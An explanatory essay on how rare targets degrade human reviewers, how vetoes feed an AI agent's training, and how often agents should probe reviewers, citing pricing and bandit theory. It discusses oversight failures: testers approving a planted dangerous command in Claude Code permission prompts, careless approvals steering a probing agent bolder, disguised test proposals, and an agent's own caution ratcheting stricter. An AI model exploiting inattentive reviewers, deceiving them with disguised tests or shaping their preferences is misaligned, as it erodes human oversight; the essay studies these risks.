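Airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are nearly always absent. Research on such tasks mostly finds the opposite problem, that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the *low-prevalence effect*. In laboratory tasks, making targets rare can raise the share missed from 10% to 30% or 40%.

Signal detection theory models how people tell targets from non-targets. It describes both effects as shifts in the *decision criterion*, which measures how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target. The criterion is zero when a person leans neither way, positive when they lean towards "not a target", and negative when they lean towards "target". The theory separates this leaning from *sensitivity*, which is how well the person can tell targets from non-targets.

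For a manager, the target is an order that should be vetoed. Suppose a manager with a neutral criterion catches 80% of unwanted orders and wrongly vetoes 20% of acceptable ones. If the manager's sensitivity stays fixed and only the criterion moves, the results are as follows.

| Criterion | Unwanted orders vetoed | Acceptable orders vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (quick to veto) | 91% | 37% |
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
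| +0.5 (slow to veto) | 63% | 9% |

The low-prevalence effect moves a reviewer down this table, while concept change moves them up. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's criterion was higher by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the larger and more precise studies found smaller shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified.

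The shift was also larger when people found out after every answer whether they had been right. This helps explain why the two lines of research disagree, since nobody told Levari and colleagues' students whether a dot was "really" blue. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback changed the effect of prevalence on judgements of coloured dots, and later researchers tried the same comparison on medical images.

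### Blood cells, with and without feedback

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals (mostly laboratory technologists) whether pictures of white blood cells showed a blast cell, which is often a sign of leukaemia. Each person judged two sets of 360 pictures, one with feedback after every answer and one without. Half of the first 120 pictures in each set showed blast cells, but only 20% of the remaining 240 did, and nobody told the participants about the change.

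With feedback, both groups became slower to say "blast" when blast cells became rarer. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly, and the slight movement in the direction of concept change could easily be chance. The professionals were more accurate than the novices (80% against 68%) and shifted less. Professionals who examined over 1,000 blood samples a year shifted as clearly as those who examined fewer than 500.

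Lyu and colleagues suggest that people use feedback to balance misses against false alarms. Suppose a person misclassifies 20% of blast cells and 20% of normal ones. In 100 pictures, half of them showing blast cells, this person misses ten blast cells and raises ten false alarms. If only 20 of the pictures show blast cells, the person misses four and raises 16 false alarms. Most of the mistakes the person hears about are then false alarms, and the obvious correction is to say "blast" less often. Without feedback, the person would not learn that false alarms now outnumber misses.

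Feedback on a set with few targets affects how people judge later sets. Novices who had just finished the set with feedback remained reluctant to say "blast" throughout the next 120 pictures, although half of those showed blast cells. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) reports the same effect among 803 people who sorted pictures of moles from skin cancers in an online app. After a round with feedback and few cancers, people missed more cancers in the next round, even if they played it days later. Rounds without feedback had no reliable influence on the next one.

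Lyu and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests when to expect each effect.

| What the reviewer knows | Usual result when targets become rare |
|---|---|
| Whether each answer was right | Misses more |
| Nothing about single answers, but how rare targets are | Misses more |
| Neither, and the standard is vague ("blue", "unethical") | Concept widens |
| Neither, and the standard is clearer (faces, cells) | Small, mixed or no change |

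In Levari and colleagues' study, people who were warned that blue dots would become rarer still widened their idea of blue, which doesn't fit this scheme well. But the warning gave only the direction of the change, while people in the studies behind the second row knew roughly how common targets were.

An office manager probably falls into different rows for different parts of the job. Whether a lamp is too garish has no right answer beyond the manager's own view, much like the ethics of an itching plant. A duplicate invoice is plainly a mistake, and the manager knows that duplicates are rare. The same person could therefore become fussier about lamps while letting more duplicate invoices through. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which gave one reviewer both kinds of decision.

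### One dangerous command in a long session

Dangerous commands are rare targets in a coding agent's permission prompts, since nearly all the prompts are harmless and users approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's test recreated these conditions by planting one dangerous command in each paid tester's session. A research vendor ran the test as a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured, and the dangerous command never ran, even if they approved it.

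Testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the low-prevalence effect, because each harmless approval gives the tester another reason to expect the next prompt to be harmless.

But the test cannot show that rarity was the cause. Every tester saw exactly one dangerous command, so there was no comparison group that saw them often. Testers who had answered 50 prompts were also more tired, and they may have been people who clicked faster from the start. Fatigue is a plausible cause, since practitioners questioned by Salerno and colleagues described giving up on reviewing the information in prompts because of time pressure, tiredness or sheer volume. Developers would need to know which cause matters more, because showing fewer prompts would reduce fatigue but might not help at all if the cause is rarity.

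Anthropic also had a stake in the result. It published the figures in the announcement that made an automated check the default in Claude Code, replacing manual review, its longtime default. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and that rate did not fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic decided what to test and which results to publish, and the published results made the new default look much better than the old one.

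The choice of commands matters too. A general-purpose classifier should recognise commands that are dangerous in any setting. Whether other commands are harmful depends on something the user knows, such as which folder holds the only copy of a client's data. A programmer working on their own project might catch those better than the classifier, but the testers were not working on their own projects.

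Part of the result holds despite these doubts. The test measured what people did rather than what they said they would do, and with over a thousand testers, the overall refusal rate of 13.6% is accurate to about two percentage points either way. It is good evidence that people who answer a stream of similar prompts, with nothing of their own at risk, miss obvious dangers most of the time. It is much weaker evidence of how often a careful programmer misses them. The fall to 5% is less certain because the announcement doesn't include the number of testers who had reached 50 prompts when they saw the command.

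Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users choose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

### What reaches the training data

Suppose that 200 of the agent's first 1,000 orders are unwanted, and the manager catches 80% of them, making 160 vetoes. Later only 20 orders in 1,000 are unwanted, and the manager, who has come to expect good orders, catches half, making ten vetoes. Unwanted orders have fallen to a tenth of their earlier number, but vetoes have fallen to a sixteenth, so a developer who counts vetoes will overestimate the agent's improvement.

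The approvals are also less reliable, as with the catered lunches that a distracted manager kept approving. The agent could then return to orders it had dropped. Under the 25% rule, it would stop drafting unwanted orders while the manager approved 20% of them, and start again once the manager approved 50%. As unwanted orders became more common, the manager would presumably start to notice them, so this process may limit itself, but the office would still pay for the orders approved in the meantime.

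A larger share of the remaining vetoes are also mistakes. If the manager wrongly vetoes 2% of acceptable orders, the early period has 16 wrong vetoes and 160 correct ones. The later period has about 20 wrong vetoes and ten correct ones, so two in three vetoes would teach the agent to avoid something the manager wants.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) traced such errors from people into a trained model. They ran contests on the same app Wolfe used, in which 290 people looked for blast cells in pictures, 20% of which showed blasts. When 20% of the practice pictures with feedback also showed blasts, nine people's combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blast cells. An image classifier trained on those answers missed 24% of the blast cells in new pictures.

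Adding reviewers does not reliably fix this, because rarity biases them all in the same direction. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, only 10% of the pictures showed blast cells, and people missed 51% of those pictures. Majority votes of seven people did no better. When each person is more likely to miss a target than to catch it, a majority usually misses it too. If three reviewers each catch 40% of unwanted orders independently, a majority of them catches only 35%. Requiring only one veto would catch 78%, but every mistaken veto by any of the three would also count.

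A model trained on perfectly correct labels is still biased when one category is rare. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on sequences in which one category became scarce. On a test set with a similar mix, it recognised nearly all the common items but only 61% of the rare ones. People in Levari and colleagues' experiments had done the opposite, putting items in the rare category more readily as it became scarcer. A developer who replaces a tired reviewer with a classifier trained on few vetoes may therefore find that the classifier also lets too much through.

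Epping and colleagues found that people missed fewer blast cells in the real stream when half of the practice pictures showed them, though they also raised more false alarms. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no, and then correcting the answers using pictures with known labels, cut misses to about 9% with false alarms at about 3%. This correction requires cases where somebody can establish the right answer, so an office could use it for duplicate invoices but hardly for lamps.

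*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. Unlike probes, which help the agent learn what the manager wants, planted errors measure the manager's attention. With about 25 planted errors, a developer could estimate a 50% catch rate with a standard error of ten percentage points. If the manager caught half, the developer could then infer from ten correct vetoes that there were about 20 unwanted orders.

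### Could an agent's caution feed on itself?

Concept change would have the opposite effect on the training data. Suppose the agent stops proposing the boldest orders, and the manager, who now sees only modest ones, starts to veto the boldest of those. The agent learns the stricter standard and proposes even more modest orders, which shifts the manager's comparisons again. The agent's own caution would be tightening the manager's standard, but the agent would treat the change as new information about what the manager wants.

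Nobody has tested this with an AI proposer. In their experiments, Levari and colleagues fixed in advance how the mix of proposals would change, so a student's rejections didn't affect which proposals came next. The spiral is an inference from their result and the way agents learn from vetoes.

How far the limit on acceptable proposals could fall depends on how much the reviewer judges proposals by comparing them with each other. Suppose the manager's own standard is 0.70 on the previous section's scale of boldness, and the agent's proposals are spread evenly below that. Suppose also that comparison alone would make the manager veto the top tenth of the range on offer, and that the agent learns the new limit exactly after each round. If the manager judged only by comparison, the limit would shrink by a tenth every round and reach 0.24 after ten rounds. If the manager gave equal weight to comparison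 and the fixed standard, the limit would settle at about 0.64, and with four-fifths of the weight on comparison, it would settle at 0.50. Under these assumptions, the agent ends up proposing nothing but printer paper only if the manager judges by comparison alone.

There are other reasons to expect a limited effect. The manager sees furniture in catalogues and other people's offices, not only in the agent's orders. The ethics-board students made 240 decisions in one sitting, while a manager's may be spread over months. Tired reviewers veto less, which counteracts the effect. The risk is probably greatest for a reviewer who handles many proposals on matters of taste, learns little about how they turn out, and has few other examples to compare them with, such as someone who approves an AI system's marketing copy all day.

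The stricter line is also not necessarily a mistake. Levari and colleagues say that a shopper's idea of "ripe" should stretch when yellow bananas are scarce, but that a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. If the manager is spending their own budget and has grown used to better chairs, the new vetoes may be a fair guide to what they want. But if the manager is applying a firm policy that has not changed, the agent should not adopt the stricter line.

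Researchers could test whether the spiral happens by repeating the ethics-board study with a model that writes the proposals and learns from each participant's rejections. A second group would review proposals from a model that never learns. At the end, both groups would judge the original mix of proposals. The spiral would be real if the participants with the learning model had become stricter and their model's proposals had become blander.

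Until someone tests this, a developer could watch for vetoes of orders that closely resemble ones the manager approved a year earlier. Asking the manager to be more consistent probably wouldn't help, since it didn't help the students who received that instruction. Showing the old order beside the new one might, because it restores a comparison the manager lost when the agent became cautious.

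## How often should a system propose something that may be rejected?

If the purchasing agent never proposes a standing desk, the manager never gets the chance to approve one. The agent therefore has to propose some things it expects the manager to veto. Researchers call this exploration, which means acting partly to learn, even when that makes immediate success less likely. Too much exploration wastes the manager's time, but too little leaves the agent with an out-of-date estimate of what the manager would veto. Learning theorists have worked out the right balance in two simplified settings. One is apple tasting, where preferences stay fixed, and the other is selling to a buyer whose valuation keeps changing.

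### Tasting apples that look bad

In apple tasting, a learner that wrongly decides green apples are bad and always follows its own judgement will discard every green apple and never discover its mistake. Helmbold and colleagues solved this by making the learner taste a random selection of the apples it expects to be bad.

Suppose a learner that hears the right answer about every apple would discard at most *M* good apples before it learned its lesson. Now suppose it no longer hears about the apples it discards, but tastes a random share *q* of them instead. Over *T* apples, the extra tasting causes at most *qT* mistakes. The learner also repeats each of its *M* errors until a random taste exposes it, which takes 1/*q* tries on average, so those errors now add up to *M*/*q* mistakes. The total, *qT* + *M*/*q*, is lowest when *q* = √(*M*/*T*), where it equals 2√(*TM*). Raman and colleagues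 give the same expression for Helmbold and colleagues' method, plus the number of bad apples that the original learner would have eaten anyway.

If *M* is 4 and there are 10,000 apples, the learner should taste 2% of the apples it expects to be bad. It will make about 400 mistakes, compared with 4 if it got feedback on every apple. The mistake rate falls as the number of apples grows. With a million apples, the learner should taste 0.2% of those it expects to be bad, and mistakes fall from 4% of apples to 0.4%.

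### How fast mistakes accumulate

The number of mistakes also depends on how much an answer about one item reveals about others. Raman and colleagues prove that, for any family of rules the reviewer might be following, the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes over *T* rounds either stays below a constant, grows like √*T*, or grows in proportion to *T*.

A manager who accepts every kind of item except one is easy to learn from. The agent proposes everything, gets one veto, and makes no more mistakes.

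The reverse rule, under which the manager accepts only one kind of item out of an endless range, produces the √*T* rate. Imagine 10,000 orders for 100 kinds of item, each needed 100 times, where the manager wants either one of these kinds or none. Trying every kind once leads to up to 100 vetoes, and trying none may lose 100 orders that the manager wanted. Either way, the loss can reach 100, the square root of 10,000. With only ten kinds, trying them all would lead to at most ten vetoes, and with 10,000 kinds needed once each, trying none would lose at most one order.

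Mistakes grow in proportion to *T* when the reviewer's rule is so flexible that past answers never settle the next case. This can happen even with a simple price limit. Suppose someone else chooses each chair the agent must consider, prices can be arbitrarily close together, and the next price always falls in the middle of the range still in doubt. The agent can then only guess, and it will be wrong about half the time.

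Devale and colleagues let the learner choose the order, and find four possible rates for *n* items: constant, growing no faster than the logarithm of *n*, roughly √*n*, and proportional to *n*. Choosing the order makes the price limit easy to learn. The agent starts with the cheapest chair and works upwards, and the first veto shows that the manager would reject every more expensive chair. But no order helps when the manager wants one kind of item out of many and the answer about one kind gives no information about another.

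| The manager's rule | Mistakes when someone else sets the order | Mistakes when the agent chooses the order |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every kind of item except one | At most 1 | At most 1 |
| Accepts only one kind out of an endless range | About √*T* | About √*T* |
| Accepts anything up to an exact price | About half of all rounds | At most 1 |

These results assume that the manager follows the rule perfectly. If some answers break it, the constant rate no longer holds. Raman and colleagues show that, even for the simplest families of rules, the learner must then expect to make at least √(*T*/8) more mistakes over *T* rounds than the best fixed rule would, or about 35 more in 10,000 rounds. An agent that learns from a real person therefore can't do all its exploring at the start and then stop.

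The learner doesn't have to choose its tests at random. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, prove that a deterministic learner can succeed wherever a randomised one can, but with somewhat more mistakes. A deterministic learner could suit a firm that wants to know in advance what its agent will try.

### Random checks on the cases that look safe

In *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020) used apple tasting to train a program to label words, for example as names of people or places, with as little help from a human expert as possible. They simulated the expert, who was always right. The program also had easily obtained rough labels from a source such as a list of known names. A second model, the difference classifier, predicted where the expert would disagree with the rough label, and the expert labeled only those words.

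The difference classifier gets one-sided feedback, because when it wrongly predicts agreement, nobody asks the expert and the mistake goes unnoticed. Brantley and colleagues therefore sent the expert some of the words on which it predicted agreement, each with probability √((*m* + 1)/*t*), where *t* is the number of expert answers so far and *m* is how many of those the classifier had predicted wrongly. This is the earlier formula with running counts in place of totals. After 100 answers and 3 mistakes, the program checks 20% of the words it would otherwise skip. After 10,000 answers, it checks 2% if there have been 3 mistakes and 10% if there have been 99.

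Brantley and colleagues tested the system on labelling names, key phrases in scientific papers and parts of speech in modern Greek. Without the random checks, it learned faster on the first two tasks but levelled off at a substantially worse score, which they attribute to biased training data. The checks made little difference on the Greek task.

Even with the checks, the full system never quite caught up on names with a simpler one that asked the expert whenever it was uncertain, probably because the difference classifier became too confident about words that were not names. The system also rarely asks for any label when its main model is confident about a word, so the random checks mostly fall on words the model is unsure about. The agent is confident that the manager would veto a desk, so a design like this would seldom test that belief.

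An office could use the same approach, with its written purchasing policy as the rough guide. The agent would follow the policy but ask the manager about orders where it predicted the manager would depart from it, plus a random selection of the rest. The formula makes checks rarer as answers accumulate, which suits the meaning of Greek words because it stays the same. But if the manager's preferences changed after 10,000 answers, the agent would need more checks, and the formula would have made them rare.

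### Following a boundary that moves

*Learning to Price Against a Moving Target* studies how to set prices when a buyer's valuation changes over time. Its main example is online advertising, where the amount an advertiser will pay shifts with how much of the day's budget is left. In each round, the seller names a price between 0 and 1, and the buyer's valuation can move up or down by at most *e*. The model applies easily to proposals and vetoes.

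| Selling | Proposing |
|---|---|
| Price | Boldness of the proposal |
| Buyer's valuation | Manager's boundary |
| Sale | Approval |
| No sale | Veto |
| A price that is too low loses the difference | A proposal that is too timid loses the difference |
| A price that is too high loses the whole sale | A proposal that is too bold achieves nothing |

The method keeps a range that must contain the boundary. With *e* at 0.0001, it works like this:

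1. The agent starts with the whole range from 0 to 1 and proposes something in the middle. An approval rules out the lower half and a veto rules out the upper half. After about seven proposals, the range is less than 0.01 wide.
2. The agent then makes its ordinary proposals at the lower end of the range, where it can count on approval.
3. After each proposal, it lowers the bottom of the range by 0.0001 and raises the top by the same amount, because the boundary may have moved in either direction. After 100 proposals, the range has grown from 0.01 to 0.03.
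4. The agent proposes at the middle again. Two answers bring the range back below 0.01, and it returns to step 2.

This works if the agent knows how fast the boundary can move. If it doesn't, it starts with a tiny guess for *e* and doubles the guess whenever an answer contradicts it. When the boundary has fallen below the range, the agent finds out immediately because its next ordinary proposal is vetoed. When the boundary has risen above the range, ordinary proposals are still approved, so the agent doesn't notice, for the same reason that loosening preferences went undetected earlier. The method therefore has the agent check by proposing at the top of the range once in each phase, at a random moment.

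Based on its current guess, the agent expects a veto in this round, so an approval shows that the boundary has moved further than the guess allows. The check has a 20% chance of catching a boundary that is above the range for 20 rounds of a 100-round phase, and it is certain to catch one that stays there for the whole phase.

After a long stretch without a contradiction, the agent halves its guess of the drift speed and probes less often. If the guess is 0.0001, this takes 100 phases of 100 proposals each, all without a contradiction. An agent using this method provably does about as well as one that knew the speed from the start, as long as the drift never speeds up. That condition is a serious restriction for an office whose preferences stay settled for years and then change.

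### The square-root rule

The phase length of 100 comes from a trade-off between the loss from probing and the loss from falling behind. Let *m* be the number of proposals in a phase and *c* the total loss from its probes, measured in units of the loss from getting nothing out of the boldest possible proposal. The loss from probing is then *c*/*m* per proposal.

Drift adds a second cost. Over a phase, the agent lowers its proposals by *em* to stay safe, while the boundary may rise by *em*. The gap between them can therefore grow to 2*em* by the end, or *em* on average. Leaving out the width of the range just after a search, the loss per proposal is

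*c*/*m* + *em*

This is lowest when the two parts are equal, at *m* = √(*c*/*e*). With *c* at 1 and *e* at 0.0001, *m* is 100.

| Proposals per phase | Cost of probing | Cost of drift | Total loss per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.101 |

Probing twice or half as often as the ideal raises the loss by only a quarter, so a developer needs only a rough idea of how fast preferences change. The ideal rate grows with the square root of that speed, so if preferences changed 100 times faster, the agent should probe only ten times as often.

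How often an agent should probe depends as much on the cost of a probe as on the speed of drift. If a wasted review costs the manager $10 of time, and the boldest order is worth $1,000 more to the office than the plainest, *c* is 0.01 and the agent should probe once every ten proposals.

Under steady drift, the best veto rate is above zero. In each phase of 100 proposals, the method makes two proposals in the middle of the range, of which the manager will veto about one, and one at the top, which the manager will usually veto. The manager therefore vetoes about 2% of proposals. An agent that had to guarantee no vetoes would have to assume that the boundary had been falling the whole time. If it started at a boldness of 0.60, after 6,000 proposals it could propose nothing bolder than printer paper.

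### Why a cleverer method would not help much

Any method that learns only from approvals and vetoes has about the same loss. In the proof, someone tosses a coin before every 100 proposals. On heads, the boundary rises by 0.0001 with each proposal, and on tails it falls by 0.0001. The agent doesn't see the coin, but it can know exactly where the boundary starts, say at 0.5.

If the agent stays below the falling path for the whole phase, the manager approves every proposal whichever way the coin landed, so the agent learns nothing. If the boundary was rising, the agent's losses over the phase add up to about 1. If the agent instead proposes something above the falling path at some point and the boundary was falling, the manager vetoes the proposal and the agent loses about 0.5. The boundary rises in half of the phases and falls in the other half, so the agent expects to lose at least about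 0.25 per phase whatever it does. Since a phase has 1/√*e* proposals, the expected loss per proposal can't shrink faster than √*e*.

The proof depends on the boundary continuing to drift in one direction. If each small change is as likely to be up as down, most cancel, and after *m* proposals the boundary has typically moved by only *e*√*m*. With *e* at 0.0001, that is 0.001 after 100 proposals, compared with 0.01 when the drift goes in one direction. The method can then use phases of about *e*^(−2/3), or 464 proposals, and its loss per proposal shrinks like *e*^(2/3) (ignoring constants and logarithms). This fits a manager whose moods vary from week to week, but not a growing firm whose budget rises every year.

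### Sudden changes

Many preferences stay the same for a long time and then change suddenly. *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments* (Feng and Rezaeimoghadam, 2026) covers any pattern of change, including this one, as long as the changes add up to no more than a known total *V* over *T* rounds. In the simple version of its method, the agent searches for the boundary, then proposes a little below the range it has found. It searches again after every veto and at fixed intervals.

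The agent searches regularly to detect upward jumps, which never cause a veto. Without these searches, it could lose the same amount on every remaining proposal.

Their analysis also suggests how wide the margin should be. Without a margin, the smallest fall in the boundary would cause a veto and a new search. The best margin is about √(*V*/*T*), and the best interval between searches is about √(*T*/*V*). Over 10,000 proposals in which the boundary moves by a total of 1, this gives a margin of 0.01 and a search every 100 proposals, the same frequency as under steady drift. But because the boundary might have jumped anywhere, the agent has to search the whole range each time, which takes about seven proposals instead of two. In the worst case, searches would use about 1,400 of the 10,000 proposals.

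### Cheap vetoes

In some work, a veto is not much worse than a timid proposal, although the methods so far treat it as far worse. If an assistant drafts an email that is slightly too blunt, the user asks for another version, and the harm is about the same as if the draft had been slightly too polite.

*Learning to Price Against a Moving Target* covers this case by setting the loss equal to the distance between the proposal and the boundary, in either direction. The best method is then to always propose the middle of the range. Each answer halves the range and drift adds 2*e* to its width, so the width settles at 4*e*. After that, the proposal is never more than about 2*e*, or 0.0002, from the boundary, which is about a hundredth of the total loss under the square-root rule.

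People would veto about half of the proposals. The best veto rate for the same speed of drift can therefore be about 2% or about 50%, depending only on how bad a veto is. A developer who sets one veto target for every kind of task will have the wrong target for most of them.

When the penalty for a veto is small, the researchers can also guarantee good results even if the speed of drift changes arbitrarily and the agent doesn't know that speed, though the guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor. They could not guarantee this when the penalty is large.

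### When the reviewer answers wrongly

Every search described so far treats each answer as correct. If the manager vetoes one mid-range order by mistake, the agent rules out every order above it, and a method that assumes a fixed boundary would never propose those orders again.

Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing*, study a fixed valuation with up to *C* false answers. Before each halving, their method repeats the question at both ends of the current range. The answers should be an approval at the bottom and a veto at the top, and if either is different, the method returns to the previous, wider range. These checks triple the number of proposals per step when the search goes smoothly. Once the range is narrow enough, the agent proposes at the lower end and occasionally checks the top, less often over time. With a moving boundary, the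 agent could not let those checks die out.

The total loss has one term proportional to *C* and another that grows very slowly with time. No fixed method can avoid the first term. If the boundary might be at 1/3 or 2/3, *C* false answers can make the two cases look identical for *C* rounds, and any proposal made in those rounds will be badly wrong in one case or the other.

The guarantee is valuable when the reviewer makes occasional mistakes, but it gives little protection when the reviewer approves proposals without reading them, because *C* then grows with the number of proposals. Probing such a reviewer can do damage. An agent that proposes at the top of its range and gets a careless approval will conclude that the boundary has risen, and it will make bolder ordinary proposals. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved a plainly dangerous command, and an agent that probed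 reviewers like them would keep moving its estimate in the wrong direction. A developer should therefore measure how attentive a reviewer is before letting an agent probe.

### Can varied work replace deliberate probing?

There is a good argument that agents explore more than they need to. The office's needs vary from week to week, and the agent might learn what it needs to know from this variety, without deliberate tests. For example, if an employee brings a doctor's note recommending a standing desk, the agent expects approval, proposes the desk, and learns something about desks in general from the answer.

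Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) state this idea mathematically in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*. In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees some facts about each case, such as a patient's history, before it picks an option. A "greedy" learner always picks the option it currently thinks best. Bastani and colleagues prove that with two options, a greedy learner can do as well in the long run as one that explores, if the cases are varied enough. Their condition, called covariate diversity, is that whatever the learner currently believes, each option still looks best to it for a varied set of cases.

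*Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) strengthens this by showing that, under similar conditions, a greedy learner nearly matches the best possible algorithm on the same problem. Bastani and colleagues also cite an experiment by other researchers on 524 public datasets, in which a greedy learner beat many alternatives on more than 400. In most of those cases, deliberate exploration did more harm than good.

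The purchasing agent may not meet the condition, though. If no request is strong enough to outweigh its low estimate for desks, it never proposes one. Learning to avoid vetoes makes this more likely, because it raises the agent's threshold for acting, so the agent acts in fewer and more similar cases. The proof also assumes that the source of cases and the right answers don't change.

Variety can even mislead an agent when preferences drift. Feng and Rezaeimoghadam construct an example with two qualities, which we can think of as a lamp's brightness and design. The agent learns that the manager will pay a certain amount for brightness. The manager then values brightness slightly less, and vetoes a lamp that is bright and has a little design. The agent attributes the veto to the design and concludes that the manager places almost no value on design.

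In Feng and Rezaeimoghadam's example, a shift of 0.03 in one preference produces an error of about 0.5 in the agent's estimate of the other. From then on, the agent proposes only the cheapest items when design is what matters, and the manager approves them, so nothing corrects the error. They picked the two prices to show the danger and don't claim that a real algorithm would choose them. They propose keeping several estimates at once, each allowing for a different amount of drift, and exploring whenever any of them is still uncertain.

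A sensible compromise is to rely on variety until there is evidence that it isn't enough. Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm starts without exploring and regularly tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. It explores only if the test fails, which happens when some option hasn't been tried on a varied enough set of cases. A simple version for the office would be to list the kinds of purchase the agent hasn't proposed in the past year, or has proposed only in near-identical circumstances, and to probe only those.

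### What a seller wants and a principal does not

The comparison with pricing fails in one important way. The seller's ideal price is the most the buyer will pay, which leaves the buyer with no gain from the deal. An agent scored the same way would always propose the most expensive chair the manager would accept. But the manager wants the best chair for the office, which may cost much less.

An agent should therefore use the boundary to determine what it may propose, and its knowledge of the manager's needs to choose among those options. It can then probe less often. If the office would be happy with something plainer on all but a share *f* of orders, a rise in the boundary matters only for that share. The loss from drift falls from *em* to *fem*, and the best phase length becomes √(*c*/(*fe*)). With *f* at 1 in 25, the agent should probe every 500 proposals instead of every 100.

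Some probes can do far more harm than a lost sale. If the manager approves an unwanted lamp by mistake, the office can return it, but if a programmer mistakenly approves a command that deletes the only copy of a client's data, nobody can undo it. With *c* at 10,000 instead of 1, the rule would allow one probe in 10,000 proposals, and even that assumes that someone has estimated the harm sensibly. Bastani and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where giving a patient anything but the treatment that seems best may be unethical. For irreversible actions, asking a question that carries no risk is better than probing.

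Finally, the models assume that the buyer's valuation changes independently of the seller's prices. If the agent's proposals shape the manager's tastes, each probe will seem to show that the boundary was higher than the agent thought. A seller would welcome this, but an agent is supposed to follow the manager's wishes rather than change them.

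## How can borderline proposals be put to people deliberately, and at what cost?

The purchasing agent can find out what the manager thinks of standing desks without buying one. It could ask, resubmit an order the manager once vetoed, or draft a real order and mark it as a test. These are all *probes*, proposals or questions chosen because the answer is uncertain and would be informative. The table compares six kinds, assuming as before that the agent thinks the manager would approve chairs up to $600.

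| Probe | Example | What the answer reveals | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled live proposal | A real order for a $640 chair, marked as a test of the price limit | Whether the manager will accept the chair | The label may affect the answer |
| Unlabelled live proposal | The same order with no mark | How the manager treats it in ordinary work | The manager may feel deceived on finding out |
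| Hypothetical question | "Would you approve a standing desk if someone asked for one?" | The manager's view of things the agent never proposes | People may decide differently when the order is real |
| Choice between two options | A basic chair at $450 or an adjustable one at $600 | Which one the manager prefers | Both may be unacceptable |
| Past case asked again | A desk the manager vetoed last year | Whether an old answer still holds | Ordinary inconsistency looks like a change of mind |
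| Sample of withheld proposals | Twenty orders the agent decided not to send | How many approvals the agent is missing | Most of the sample wastes the manager's time |

### Should the manager know it is a test?

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, usually hide their probes among ordinary recommendations. *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Kim, 2021) compared this with showing the probes openly. On each of two screens, 94 online workers chose a film to watch. On one screen, 40% of the recommended films were random picks, mixed in without a label. The other screen showed the random picks in a separate panel called "Random movies".

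People interacted with the openly random films 1.71 times on average and with the disguised ones 0.97 times. They used the genuine recommendations about equally on both screens. They rated the open version 0.2 to 0.3 points higher for trust and overall satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 4.

The label came with a separate panel, so the layout may explain part of the difference. A viewer can also ignore a panel of random films, while a manager has to answer every order. Nor do more clicks show whether a label makes answers less accurate. A manager who knows an order is a test might judge it more generously or more strictly.

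Even so, labelling is probably the better choice for an agent that works with the same person for years. A manager who found out that some past orders were disguised tests would have reason to doubt all the others.

### Questions about things that never happen

Hypothetical questions let a system ask about actions that would be too harmful to try. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a method called ReQueST on this idea. The system first learns a simulator of its surroundings. It uses the simulator to invent behaviour, asks a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and learns from the labels. It invents four kinds of behaviour:

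- behaviour it is least sure how to rate
- behaviour it rates highly, in case the rating is too generous
- behaviour it rates as worst, in case it has the wrong idea of what is unsafe
- behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled so far

In a simple navigation task with simulated users, the agent trained this way never entered an unsafe area. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time.

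Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated this with people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a 3D game to provide data for the simulator, and one contractor spent ten hours rating 700 imagined clips. In a version of the game with a cliff edge, this led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard method, and most of those falls were the contractors' own. Rating the clips took 6% of the human time, and the rest went into making them realistic. An office agent avoids most of that work, because it can describe a desk well enough with a picture and a price.

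Language models can also write the questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had models ask users open-ended questions or make up edge cases. The answers were often more informative than instructions or labelled examples that users wrote on their own, and users said the questions raised points they had not thought of.

A few answers can be enough to predict many others. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people what personal data an AI assistant could share in various imagined situations. Without any of a person's past answers, a model predicted their decisions with 67% accuracy. Adding their answers to one to four past requests raised accuracy by 10.8%, and with more history it reached 85%.

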